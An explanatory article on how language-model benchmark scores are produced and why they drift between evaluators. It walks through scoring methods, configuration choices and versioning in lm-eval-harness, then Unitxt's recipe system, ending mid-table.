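# Reproducing and comparing AI benchmark scores: evaluation harnesses, shared catalogues and configuration drift

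## How a benchmark score is produced

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. In an example from the machine-learning writer Raschka, a model that answers 14,000 of 16,000 questions correctly scores 87.5%. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and other people use them to choose between models or to judge what a model can do.

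Turning a benchmark's questions into a percentage score takes a good deal of software, and whoever sets it up has to make decisions that the benchmark leaves open. Two evaluators who decide differently can publish different scores for the same model under the same benchmark name. Evaluators can record these decisions with shared tools, chiefly the Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-eval-harness), from the research group EleutherAI, and Unitxt, a library of reusable evaluation parts. Following a single question through the process is the easiest way to see which decisions need recording.

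### One question, from dataset row to percentage

ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions. *Evaluating LLaMA on MCQA* (Musil, 2024) uses one of them as a teaching example: what will most likely result if a high-pressure system stays over an area for a long time? The options are fog, rain, drought and tornado. The right answer is drought, which random guessing would pick 25% of the time.

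In the dataset, this question is a row with fields for the text, the labelled options and the key, C. A prompt template turns the row into the text the model receives. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes two templates that evaluators use for ARC. The "cloze" template gives the question followed by the word "Answer:" and omits the options. The "MMLU-style" template lists the options, labelled A to D, and the model is meant to answer with a letter. The evaluator may precede either with few-shot examples, which are solved questions that show the model what an answer should look like. A run without them is "zero-shot". Lm-eval-harness takes the examples from a part of the dataset reserved for them if there is one, otherwise from the training or validation questions, and as a last resort from other test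 questions.

Before the model runs, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. An evaluator can get an answer from those probabilities in two ways.

Log-likelihood scoring has the model write nothing. The harness appends each option to the prompt in turn and works out how probable the model finds it. For a prompt x and an option y made of k tokens, it adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

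log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The option with the highest sum of log-probabilities counts as the model's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "rain", a single token, a probability of 0.12 after the cloze prompt. The correct answer, "drought", splits into two tokens with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, which multiply to 0.09. "Fog" and "tornado", one token each, get 0.03 and 0.01. The sums for rain and drought are −2.12 and −2.41, so the harness records "rain" and marks the question wrong. Each extra token adds another negative number to the sum, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage, so many evaluators divide each sum by the option's length. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −1.20 for drought and −2.12 for rain, so the harness marks the question right even though the model's probabilities have not changed.

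In generative scoring, the model writes a reply. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while sampling draws a token at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how often less likely tokens are drawn. Generation stops at a token limit or a stop sequence, a string that makes the software halt. Evaluators have to use generative scoring for many models available only over the internet, because those models' interfaces do not return token probabilities.

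A program then has to find the answer in the reply, usually with a search pattern. Suppose the model writes, "A high-pressure system brings dry, sinking air, so the answer is C." A pattern that takes the first standalone capital letter from A to D matches the article "A" and returns option A, fog. A pattern that takes the last such letter returns C. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, found a released benchmark whose extractor takes the first answer letter in an explanation.

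The harness compares each answer with the key and records a one for a match or a zero otherwise. Some replies contain no answer that the harness can read, and the evaluator must decide whether to count these as wrong or exclude them from the total. With 100 questions, 60 right answers and 20 unreadable replies, the score is 60% if the unreadable replies count as wrong and 75% if they are excluded.

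A benchmark score also depends on how results are averaged across subjects. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in one subject and 450 of 900 in another. Pooling all the questions (the micro average) gives 54%, while averaging the two subject scores (the macro average) gives 70%. MMLU's official script pools the questions. According to Biderman and colleagues, the choice of average shifts MMLU results by several percentage points, and papers often do not report which one they used.

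A single run can produce more than one score. The sample output in LM Evaluation Harness' *Quickstart* shows the old model GPT-2 on the sentence-completion benchmark HellaSwag. It lists two accuracies for the same questions, 28.9% by raw log-likelihood and 31.1% after correction for length.

### The score belongs to a model and a pipeline

Berriche and colleagues put this whole path into one formula. For a model m,

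S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

which reads from the inside out. D is the dataset: the questions, their coverage and the quality of the answer key. P is the prompt specification, which covers instructions, few-shot examples, chat formatting and any demands about the form of the answer. I is inference, the step in which the model runs, with its decoding settings, token limit, stop sequences and serving software. E is extraction and scoring, and A is aggregation, the step from single marks to a benchmark score.

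The model enters at one place, inside I. Everything else is the work of whoever built the benchmark or ran it, so the score belongs to the model and the pipeline together. This matters most when somebody compares two published figures. If S and S′ are two pipelines for one benchmark, and m and n are two models, then

S(m) − S′(n) = [S(m) − S(n)] + [S(n) − S′(n)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models under one pipeline, which is what the reader wants to know. The second is the difference the pipelines make to a single model. Published scores give only the sum of the two, and the second bracket can be larger. In the audit, a single pipeline choice could move a score by more than 80 percentage points.

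An evaluation harness is software that runs many benchmarks on many models through one interface and computes the scores. A task definition is the file or code that specifies how a harness turns a dataset into prompts and how it turns model outputs into scores. LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture* calls this a "task". A catalogue is a shared store of named, reusable parts, such as dataset loaders, prompt templates and metrics, that an evaluator can combine into an evaluation.

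The configuration is the full set of choices behind a score. Berriche and colleagues track nine of its fields: prompt template, chat formatting, decoding, maximum output length, stop sequences, extraction rule, scoring rule, treatment of invalid replies, and aggregation. The configuration also includes the data and software versions. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) treats the computing environment as another possible part of what a score describes.

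Configuration drift occurs when a benchmark's configuration differs between evaluators or changes over time, and the difference isn't visible from the shared benchmark name. It can happen within a single tool. Before version 0.4.0, lm-eval-harness showed the model MMLU's lettered options but scored the full text of each answer, whereas the benchmark's original method scores the letter.

Other writers use some of these words differently. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance on testing advanced AI from a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls a harness an "evaluation framework", and its nearest term to configuration is "evaluation protocol". The word "harness" is more likely to cause confusion. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) uses it for the program that gives a model its tools, manages its context and controls when the model stops, which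 is usually called a scaffold.

### Repeatable, reproducible, comparable, valid

People use "reproducible" to mean several different things, and an example helps distinguish them. Suppose a team runs model M on 100 science questions, including the weather question, using the cloze prompt and log-likelihood scoring, and gets 72%.

If the team reruns the same code with the same settings and gets 72% again, the result is repeatable. Even this minimal standard is not always met. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one unchanged configuration of LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of how well models use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The model approached the tasks differently from run to run, and the grader, itself a language model, wrote new grading criteria each time. Switching off random sampling by setting the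 temperature to zero reduces this variation, but NAAIMES warns that outputs can still vary, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

Reproducibility is a harder test, in which a second team writes its own code from the description and also gets 72%, within the expected error. Usage of the term varies. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, now calls a result "replicated" if a second team builds everything independently and "reproduced" if it reruns the first team's own materials. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions. In writing on benchmarks, "reproducible" covers both.

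Matching the obvious settings is not enough to make scores comparable. *SafetyRepro* (2026) describes running one model through lm-eval-harness and two other packages, HELM and Inspect, with the same numerical precision, greedy decoding, no few-shot examples, 300 questions and the same random seed. The paper does not treat the results as a clean comparison of the three packages, because each scored something different. On the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA, for example, lm-eval-harness scored log-probabilities over a fixed set of answers.

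Comparability concerns two models. Suppose the second team instead used lettered options and written replies, and scored model N at 81%, nine points above model M. Each team can reproduce its own score exactly, but the gap does not show that N is better, because N might have scored 70% with the first team's code.

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested twelve open-weight models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations, which differed only in option order, prompt format and scoring method. Decoding was greedy, so random sampling could not explain any differences. The score for gemma4-31b ranged from 31% to 89%. Four models came first under at least one configuration, but two of them led under only one configuration each, one by a single question and the other by three. Which model came first was therefore rather more stable than the scores. It is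 debatable whether all 26 configurations are equally reasonable, but Parupudi took every one from published practice.

Scores can be comparable even when models are given different prompts. NAAIMES recommends always grading models the same way, but allows the prompt to be adapted to each model if the aim is to find out the best it can do.

When two models go through the same pipeline and one scores higher, we still need to establish what it is better at. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. The paper separates the phenomenon from the task and the metric. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with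 the right answer. Drawing conclusions about the phenomenon from the metric requires a separate argument. For instance, problems from a calculator-free exam use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so success on them does not predict success with larger numbers. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

Repeating the evaluation carefully cannot provide that evidence. The extractor that read "A high-pressure system" as the answer A, fog, would make the same mistake on every run and for every model that opens its replies with "A". Its scores would be repeatable, a second team that copied the rule would reproduce them, and two models graded by it would be held to the same rule, but the scores would still partly measure how a model begins its replies.

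### Why evaluators built shared harnesses

Many of these difficulties arise because, as Biderman and colleagues, who develop lm-eval-harness, point out, many well-known benchmarks are older than the models people now run on them. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests from 2019 and before, were designed for models that are trained further on a supplied training set and choose from a closed list of labels. Others, such as ARC (2018) and HellaSwag (2019), had to be adapted for models that continue a text, with no original code to show how. Of the benchmarks on a timeline Biderman and colleagues drew up, only MMLU and MATH are still commonly run the way their own papers describe.

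Each team wrote its own evaluation code. For ARC, many followed the 2020 paper on GPT-3, which introduced the cloze prompt and described most of its methods in some detail but did not include code. Later papers cited that setup but changed it slightly, often without mentioning the change. Biderman and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone. By 2023, three implementations of MMLU gave the same models different scores and rankings.

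Newer benchmarks come with code, but evaluators still reimplement them. The research group Epoch AI looked at GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions released with code for running it. Hardly anyone uses that code today, because evaluators prefer to add the questions to the system they use for their other benchmarks. Epoch AI found four different prompts in four popular libraries, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Reimplementation seems to have done little harm in this case, since the scores that developers publish agree with independent runs.

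Documentation often gives evaluators too little information to reproduce a benchmark's configuration. Berriche and colleagues audited eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 configuration fields from the documentation alone.

A shared harness lets one group make these decisions once, in public, so that everyone else can reuse or dispute them. NAAIMES recommends such software to outside evaluators partly because it lowers the risk of errors in home-made code. Official guidance is still new. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Researchers had meanwhile settled on naming the lm-eval-harness task they ran and the version of the code, a practice Biderman and colleagues call a de facto reporting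 standard.

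## How lm-eval-harness defines and runs a task

If a score is labelled "arc_challenge, lm-eval-harness 0.4.12", a reader can look up a short text file and the code that reads it. Together, the file and code specify most of the choices behind the score. The person running the harness can override many of these choices, and a few are made outside the library.

The library includes more than 60 academic benchmarks, with hundreds of subtasks and variants, according to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), the May 2026 release description. The library's maintainers, Biderman and colleagues, take no position on which benchmarks people should run, but they have firm views on how to run each one and build them into defaults that users can change.

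### A task file, line by line

Task definitions are usually files in YAML, a plain-text format made up of names and values. The weather question comes from ARC-Challenge, and the file that Biderman and colleagues print for that benchmark has three lines:

```
include: arc_easy.yaml
task: arc_challenge
dataset_name: ARC-Challenge
```

The first line imports every setting from the ARC-Easy file, which covers the easier part of the same dataset. The other two lines replace the task's name and data. In version 0.4.2, the ARC-Easy file contains the following settings.

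| Setting | What the harness does with it |
|---|---|
| `dataset_path: allenai/ai2_arc` | Downloads the dataset of this name from the Hugging Face Hub, a public website for models and data |
| `dataset_name: ARC-Easy` | Selects one part of that dataset |
| `training_split: train` and `validation_split: validation` | Draws few-shot examples from these questions |
| `test_split: test` | Tests the model on these questions |
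| `output_type: multiple_choice` | Scores each option by its log-likelihood |
| `doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"` | Builds the prompt (`\n` starts a new line) |
| `doc_to_choice: "{{choices.text}}"` | Takes the full text of the options as the candidate answers |
| `doc_to_target: "{{choices.label.index(answerKey)}}"` | Finds the position of the right answer from the key |
| `metric: acc` with `aggregation: mean` | Gives each question a one or a zero and averages them |
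| `higher_is_better: true` | Notes which direction counts as an improvement |
| `version: 1.0` | Prints this number with the results |

A dataset row is a "doc" in the harness, hence the names of the three template settings. Double braces show where the harness inserts a value from the row. For the weather question, it sends the model "Question:", the question itself and, on a new line, "Answer:". The key is C, the third label, so the correct answer is the third candidate, drought. Changing two lines would turn this cloze task into an MMLU-style one. `doc_to_text` would list the lettered options, and `doc_to_choice` would supply the letters instead of the full answers.

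Any setting the file omits takes the default given in EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*. By default, the harness shows no few-shot examples, puts one space between the prompt and the answer, and runs each question once. A user who asks for five examples gets five random ones, unless the file sets the sampler to `first_n`, which takes the first five. MMLU's file does this, so every question in a subject comes with the same examples. A task author can also write the examples into the file.

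Tasks in which the model writes a reply need a few more settings. In the GSM8K example from EleutherAI's tutorial *Your First Task*, the output type is `generate_until`, and `generation_kwargs` turns sampling off and stops the model at the first blank line. The metric, `exact_match`, gives credit only when the reply is identical to the reference answer, although the task author can set it to ignore capitalization or punctuation. In the tutorial this metric applies by default, but EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics* lists no default for generation tasks and requires task authors to name a metric, so it is safer to name one.

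Models rarely reply with only the reference answer, so most generation tasks also need filters, which process the reply before grading. *Scoring & Metrics* gives an example with two filters. One extracts the number after "The answer is" for grading, and the other keeps the whole reply. If the right answer is 42, the reply "The answer is 42" passes under the first filter and fails under the second, while a bare "42" fails under the first and passes under the second. The harness reports a score for each filter, so a published score needs both the task name and the filter name.

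Some of a task's behaviour may be defined outside its YAML file, because the file can call a Python function to clean the data or build the prompt, or pass the work to a Unitxt recipe. In *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, their notes on version 0.4.12, Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) report a bug in one such Python function, used for GPQA, that had been corrupting answers containing brackets, including mathematical expressions. Someone who copied only the YAML settings would not have known that the function existed.

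### What the harness sends to the model

The LM Evaluation Harness documentation lists four output types. Three of them are scoring a given answer, scoring a whole text, and generating a reply. The fourth is multiple choice, which the harness runs by scoring each option in turn.

To score an answer, the harness sends a log-likelihood request with a context and a continuation. For the weather question, the context is the prompt and the continuation is " drought". Three more requests cover the other options. As Biderman and colleagues describe, the backend, which is the software that runs the model, joins the context and continuation tokens, drops the last one because nothing comes after it, and passes the rest through the model. The model gives next-token probabilities at every input position, so a single pass covers the whole answer, and the harness adds up the logarithms of the answer tokens'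 probabilities. The backend also reports whether every answer token was the model's most probable choice, in which case greedy decoding would have produced the same answer.

If every option is one token long, as letters usually are, scoring takes less compute because the harness can read all four probabilities from the same pass.

The harness puts the space at the start of " drought" rather than at the end of the prompt because many tokenizers treat a word and the space before it as one token. Ending the prompt with the space would split the text in a way that was rare in the training data. EleutherAI therefore warns task authors not to add spaces at the ends of their templates.

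Scoring a whole text requires a rolling log-likelihood request, which has no separate context. Evaluators use it to measure how well a model predicts ordinary writing. The traditional measure is perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) )

A lower figure means better prediction. The trouble is that N depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models give the same 100-byte text a total log-likelihood of −40, but one tokenizer splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25. The perplexities are exp(2.0) = 7.4 and exp(1.6) = 5.0, although both models found the text equally probable. The harness gets round this by reporting perplexity per word and per byte, together with bits per byte:

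BPB = −Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / (B × ln 2)

Here B is the length of the text in bytes. Both models score 40 / (100 × 0.693) = 0.58.

A model can take in only so many tokens at once, so the harness cuts long texts into pieces and scores each separately. If the limit is 2,048 tokens, a 4,500-token document becomes pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 404 tokens. The first few tokens of a piece are hard to predict because little or nothing comes before them. A model with a higher limit needs fewer pieces, which improves its score. Overlapping the pieces would reduce this advantage, but moving forward only 512 tokens at a time, for example, would take up to four times as much computation. Biderman and colleagues chose not to overlap them.

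A generation request contains a prompt and generation settings, and the harness gets text back. Task authors can raise the `repeats` setting to have the model answer each question several times, but they also have to specify how to combine the results. According to EleutherAI, if they set `repeats` to 64 and change nothing else, the harness scores only the first reply. They can instead average the scores of all 64 replies or use pass@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

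The requests the harness can send depend on where the model runs. Models on the evaluator's own machine generally support all three types. According to EleutherAI, the harness can send only generation requests to Anthropic's models, to OpenAI's chat interface, or through LiteLLM, a gateway to more than 100 providers. The ARC-Challenge file above will therefore not run on any of them.

### Three ways to choose an option

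Once the harness has a log-likelihood for each option, it can compare them in more than one way. Biderman and colleagues define three scores that the library supports under separate metric names. For a prompt x and an option y:

- `acc` uses the plain sum of the option's token log-probabilities, log P(y | x)
- `acc_norm` divides that sum by the length of the option in bytes, log P(y | x) / bytes(y)
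- `acc_mutual_info` subtracts the option's log-likelihood without the question, log P(y | x) − log P(y | null)

The null prompt can be an empty string, a start-of-text marker or a placeholder such as "Answer:". Subtracting log probabilities is equivalent to dividing probabilities, so `acc_mutual_info` measures how many times more probable the option is after the question than after the null prompt.

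The weather question shows how much the three can differ. The probabilities after the question are the same invented ones as before, and those after "Answer:" alone are also invented.

| Option | Probability after the question | Probability after "Answer:" alone | `acc` | `acc_norm` | `acc_mutual_info` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fog | 0.03 | 0.01 | −3.51 | −1.17 | 1.10 |
| rain | 0.12 | 0.04 | −2.12 | −0.53 | 1.10 |
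| drought | 0.09 | 0.005 | −2.41 | −0.34 | 2.89 |
| tornado | 0.01 | 0.0005 | −4.61 | −0.66 | 3.00 |

The answer with the highest value in each column is selected, which is rain for `acc`, drought for `acc_norm` and tornado for `acc_mutual_info`. The model is correct only under `acc_norm`. Tornado has the highest value in the last column because it is so unlikely after "Answer:" alone that a probability of 1% with the question included is a twentyfold increase.

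The harness divides by bytes so that the divisor does not depend on the tokenizer. Dividing by tokens, as the GPT-3 paper did on some tasks, can give two models different divisors for the same answer. On other tasks, that paper used the plain sum. Dividing by length can also overcorrect. If the end of a long answer is easy to guess from its beginning, the later tokens barely lower the sum but still increase the divisor. "Drought" benefits here because its second token had a probability of 0.90. When the options are single letters, they all have the same length, so `acc` and `acc_norm` always agree.

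If the file for a multiple-choice task lists no metrics, the harness reports both `acc` and `acc_norm`. A paper that gives one accuracy for such a task should therefore name the metric.

### Chat templates and reasoning traces

The task files described so far produce a plain string of text. Most models in use today were further trained on conversations, in which special markers separate the system's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. The markers differ between models, and each model's chat template specifies where they go. The harness applies this template only if the user adds the option `--apply_chat_template`.

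Besides adding the markers, applying the chat template makes the harness turn each few-shot example into a user message followed by an assistant reply, as EleutherAI's *Chat Templates* explains. Without the template, the examples form one continuous text. The harness also removes the space before the answer, so in the weather question it scores "drought" instead of " drought", which a tokenizer may split differently. Users can also add a system instruction, and task authors can use the `gen_prefix` setting to supply the opening words of the reply, such as "The answer is:". All of these changes can occur under the same task name and version.

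Mistakes in prompt formatting are easy to miss. Sutawika and colleagues report that until version 0.4.12, running MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) with few-shot examples and a chat template put the example answers in the user's messages instead of the assistant's replies.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Since July 2025, users of the main local backends have been able to use the `think_end_token` argument to tell the harness which marker ends this reasoning trace, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*. The harness removes the trace and grades what remains. Otherwise, an extraction pattern might pick up an option that the model had considered and rejected.

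A related argument, `enable_thinking`, turns reasoning on for models that let the user choose, such as Qwen. Since version 0.4.12, the harness rejects `enable_thinking` for log-likelihood tasks and requires an end marker whenever reasoning is on. Sutawika and colleagues note that these invalid configurations previously "failed silently". Log-likelihood scoring measures the probability of an answer immediately after the prompt, so the model cannot reason first. An evaluator who wants a model to reason before answering the weather question has to use a generative version of the task.

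Stop sequences can also cut a model off before it answers. The tutorial's GSM8K task ends generation at the first blank line, which a model that reasons in paragraphs would reach long before its answer. Version 0.4.12 no longer passes a task's stop sequences to vLLM, a popular backend, when that backend runs a reasoning model.

A preview of version 0.5.0 makes it easier to switch between kinds of task. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* describes four built-in prompt formats: lettered multiple choice, cloze, generation, and chain-of-thought, in which the model explains its steps. A user selects one by adding it to the task name, as in `arc_easy@cloze`, and the harness supplies the matching template, request type and scoring. Existing task files will still work. The preview also lets one task belong to several groups, each with its own settings, such as a different number of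 few-shot examples. Reports will have to give the format and group along with the task name, because `arc_easy@cloze` and `arc_easy@generate` use the same questions but test the model differently.

### What makes a run repeatable

To repeat a run, a second evaluator needs the same task definition, code, data, model and settings. The harness provides several records that help, but each is incomplete.

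| Record | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Task name and version | The template, metrics and filters that the author chose | Options set by the user, code elsewhere in the library, and the data |
| Library version or commit | The task files and the code that builds prompts and computes scores | The data, the model and the software that runs it |
| Random seeds | The draw of few-shot examples and, on a given machine, random sampling | Variation from hardware, batching or a provider's servers |
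| Results file | The settings in force during the run | The contents of the dataset |
| Logged samples | The exact prompts and replies | Whether the model would give the same replies again |

A task's version number changes only if someone remembers to update it. EleutherAI asks task authors to raise the number after any breaking change and describe the change in the task's README. The maintainers have long asked users to report these versions "for comparability" (EleutherAI, *Releases*, notes on version 0.2.0).

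Even a carefully maintained task version does not track changes to the rest of the library. In version 0.4.0, a bug in the handling of stop sequences cut off some replies from Hugging Face models too early. Version 0.4.1 fixed the bug in the code that runs models, so a score could change while the task definition stayed the same. Changes to answer parsing can have a larger effect. In early 2024, a contributor revised the parsing and prompts for several tasks for version 0.4.2, and Orca 2's score on a zero-shot form of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, rose from 0% to 42%. Similar repairs have continued, and version 0.4.12 fixed a template for the reading test RACE that dropped the body of the question.

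Readers also can't tell much from the library's version number about the software that runs the model. Sutawika and colleagues explain in the release notes for version 0.4.10 that installing lm-eval-harness no longer installs any backend, so users add the one they want. Outputs from vLLM occasionally differ from those of Hugging Face's Transformers library. The maintainers treat Transformers as the reference and provide a script for comparing the two.

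The largest gap is the dataset. `dataset_path` names a dataset on the Hugging Face Hub, and the harness downloads the current version unless the task file specifies a revision. If the owner corrects an answer key or removes some questions, the same task version run with the same library version can give a different score. Owners also move or rename their datasets. The release notes for 0.4.10 and 0.4.12 list new paths for GSM8K, WinoGrande, SuperGLUE and BLiMP, among others. To keep the data fixed, an evaluator can specify a revision in `dataset_kwargs`, the setting for extra download arguments, or point the harness to a local copy. Models on the Hub can also change, and users can specify a revision for them too.

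The harness saves a results file if the user specifies an output path. The file contains the scores, the full configuration of each task, the task versions, the number of few-shot examples and the number of questions. It also records the date, the code commit, the computing environment, the version of Transformers, the tokenizer's special tokens and the model's maximum input length. If the user applied a chat template or a system instruction, the file includes its full text and a hash, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. Two evaluators can compare hashes to check that they used the same template.

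EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* gives default seeds of 0 for Python's random numbers and 1234 for NumPy, PyTorch and the choice of few-shot examples. Two people who keep these defaults will draw the same examples if the dataset has not changed. Users can also store a run's options in a YAML file and share it, but command-line options override that file, so the results file is better evidence of the settings a run used.

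Logged samples contain every prompt and reply, so other researchers can grade the replies again under a different rule without paying to rerun the model. Biderman and colleagues point out that these samples may be all that is left once a provider has retired a model. According to EleutherAI's documentation, users have to add `--log_samples` when they run the harness from the command line, while the equivalent Python function logs samples by default.

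The harness also prints a standard error next to each score. EleutherAI describes it as a bootstrap estimate. In a bootstrap, the software repeatedly draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. The spread of those scores is the standard error. For the model that got 72 of 100 science questions right, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 81%.

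According to Biderman and colleagues, this interval estimates how much the score would change with a different sample of questions from the same source. It doesn't include changes from running the same questions again with sampling on or from rewording the prompt, which an evaluator has to measure with separate runs. Before version 0.4.2, the harness reported standard errors that were far too large for groups of tasks such as MMLU, so those values need extra care in old results.

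### Whose prompt becomes the default

Most users will run whatever prompt the task file contains, so the maintainers' choice of default matters a good deal. Biderman and colleagues follow an order of priority:

1. If people who train language models broadly agree on a procedure, use theirs.
2. Otherwise, use the official implementation, if there is a clear one.
3. Otherwise, use the procedure that people who evaluate models broadly agree on.
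4. If several versions are common and none has won out, choose among them, with preference for those in papers by model trainers.

They give four reasons for putting trainers first. In their experience, trainers are harder to persuade than evaluators, so a common standard is more likely to form around what trainers already do. Many trainers also don't let outsiders use their models in the form they report on, so others can make a consistent comparison only by copying the trainers' method. Trainers tend to know earlier how best to test new models, partly because they have access first. Trainers also have enough influence that many users will follow them anyway.

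The order is mainly meant to limit the harm from comparing scores across papers. EleutherAI discourages such comparisons but expects people to make them anyway, and they are less misleading if the library's defaults match what the papers did. The maintainers originally followed the GPT-3 paper because they wanted to compare their results with it. They call the order a set of guidelines, which special circumstances can override.

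One objection to the first rule is that it lets model developers set the standard procedure. In the maintainers' own paper, Biderman and colleagues describe published evaluations as advertisements and complain that developers "grade their own homework". Developers have a reason to prefer whichever prompt suits their models, and they could settle on one that measures the skill less well than the official version does. The practical argument for the rule still seems strong, because a neutral prompt that no developer used would leave outsiders with nothing to compare against the published scores of closed models.

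Developers often don't publish how they evaluated their models, so the maintainers had to infer the procedure for ARC-Challenge. They tried several prompts and found that those with lettered options produced scores close to the published ones for Mixtral and Llama 2, while the cloze prompt did not. They concluded that the developers had probably used letters, which the technical reports did not mention. The library's own ARC file kept the cloze prompt from the GPT-3 paper.

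## How Unitxt builds an evaluation from catalogue parts

The prompt template in lm-eval-harness's ARC-Challenge file uses the dataset's own column names, such as `question` and `answerKey`, so it works only on datasets with the same column names. Someone who wants to try ten prompts on each of ten question-answering datasets might have to write a hundred templates.

Unitxt, an open-source Python library from IBM Research, keeps prompts and datasets in separate files. Each dataset needs one file that converts its columns into standard fields. Each prompt also needs only one file, because it refers to those fields and doesn't have to be rewritten for each dataset. Bandel, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unitxt* that researchers otherwise rewrite their data code for every project, which leads to hidden bugs and mismatched scores.

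### The parts

Bandel and colleagues divide an evaluation into five kinds of part: resources, tasks, templates, formats and extensions. Cards and recipes join them together.

Resources are the raw data and the metrics, which Unitxt loads from external sources such as the Hugging Face Hub, a local file or cloud storage.

A task in Unitxt is more abstract than a task in lm-eval-harness. It defines a kind of problem, such as translation or summarization, through fixed input and output fields and default metrics, and contains no data or prompt. Sentence similarity, for example, has the input fields `sentence1` and `sentence2`, the output field `label`, and Spearman correlation as its metric. Since version 1.8.0, according to IBM's release notes, task authors can also give each field a type, such as text or a list of whole numbers, so that the library can report an error when a dataset does not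 match those types.

A data-task card connects a dataset to a task by specifying where the data comes from and how to turn its columns into the task's fields. Unitxt's *Datasets*, a guide to adding data, builds a card for the English–German part of WMT16, a translation dataset. The card copies the column `translation/en` to the standard field `text`, copies `translation/de` to `translation`, and adds two fields for the names of the languages. One dataset can have several cards. For example, a set of questions and answers can have one card for answering questions and another for writing them.

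A template turns the fields into text. The guide's translation template reads "Translate this sentence from {source_language} to {target_language}: {text}." A template also contains the rules for converting the model's reply into a value that the metric can use.

A format adds the parts of the prompt that don't depend on the data or the task, including the system prompt, the labels or special tokens that separate user and assistant text, and the layout of the few-shot examples.

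Extensions are changes that an evaluator can insert between any two steps of data preparation. They can add spelling mistakes to the questions, replace words with synonyms or put random labels on the few-shot examples, which helps to test how sensitive a model is to such changes.

A recipe lists the parts for one evaluation. Bandel and colleagues give this one for STS-B, a set of sentence pairs with human ratings of how similar they are:

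```
card=cards.stsb,
template=templates.text_similarity,
sys_prompt=prompts.helpful,
format=formats.user_agent,
num_demos=1
```

### From a recipe to a score

Unitxt first prepares the data. It uses the card to load the rows and fill the fields `sentence1`, `sentence2` and `label`. The template supplies an instruction to rank the similarity of two texts from 1 to 5, followed by the texts. The format puts a system prompt about being helpful at the top and labels the user's and the agent's text.

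The recipe specifies one few-shot example, which in the paper's illustration is the pair "i love ice cream" and "i like ice cream" with the answer 4.8. The pair the model has to rate, "i hate pizza" and "i like pizza", follows. The prompt ends with the agent's label, after which the model writes its rating.

After the model replies, Unitxt starts a second pipeline to score the reply. It keeps the first non-empty line, removes spaces from both ends and converts the text to lower case. It then applies the template's rule for this kind of task, which here must produce a number. Depending on the prompt and the example, one model might reply "2.43" and another "two and a half", and the software must convert both from text to numbers before the metric can use them.

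Spearman correlation measures how well the model's ratings put the pairs in the same order as the human ratings. For n pairs with no tied ratings,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of pair i. A value of 1 means the orders are identical. Here are four pairs with invented ratings.

| Pair | Human rating | Model's reply | After conversion | Human rank | Model's rank |
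|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | "4.5" | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3.0 | "3.5" | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2.2 | "1.5" | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1.0 | "two" | 2.0 | 4 | 3 |

The model puts C and D in the wrong order, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Now suppose the evaluator switches to a template whose rule reads only digits and records zero for anything else. Pair D gets 0 instead of 2.0 and drops to fourth place, so the orders match and the score rises to 1. The model's replies are the same and the rule is worse, but the score went up because the unreadable reply happened to belong to the least similar pair.

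Unitxt keeps the wording of the prompt and the rule for reading the reply together in the template, because a prompt for a word needs a different rule from a prompt for a number. A researcher who swaps templates to measure the effect of wording may therefore also change how answers are extracted. Other swaps are less likely to change both. The table shows how changes to the STS-B recipe would affect the prompt and the scoring rule.

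| Change to the recipe | Effect on the prompt | Effect on the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
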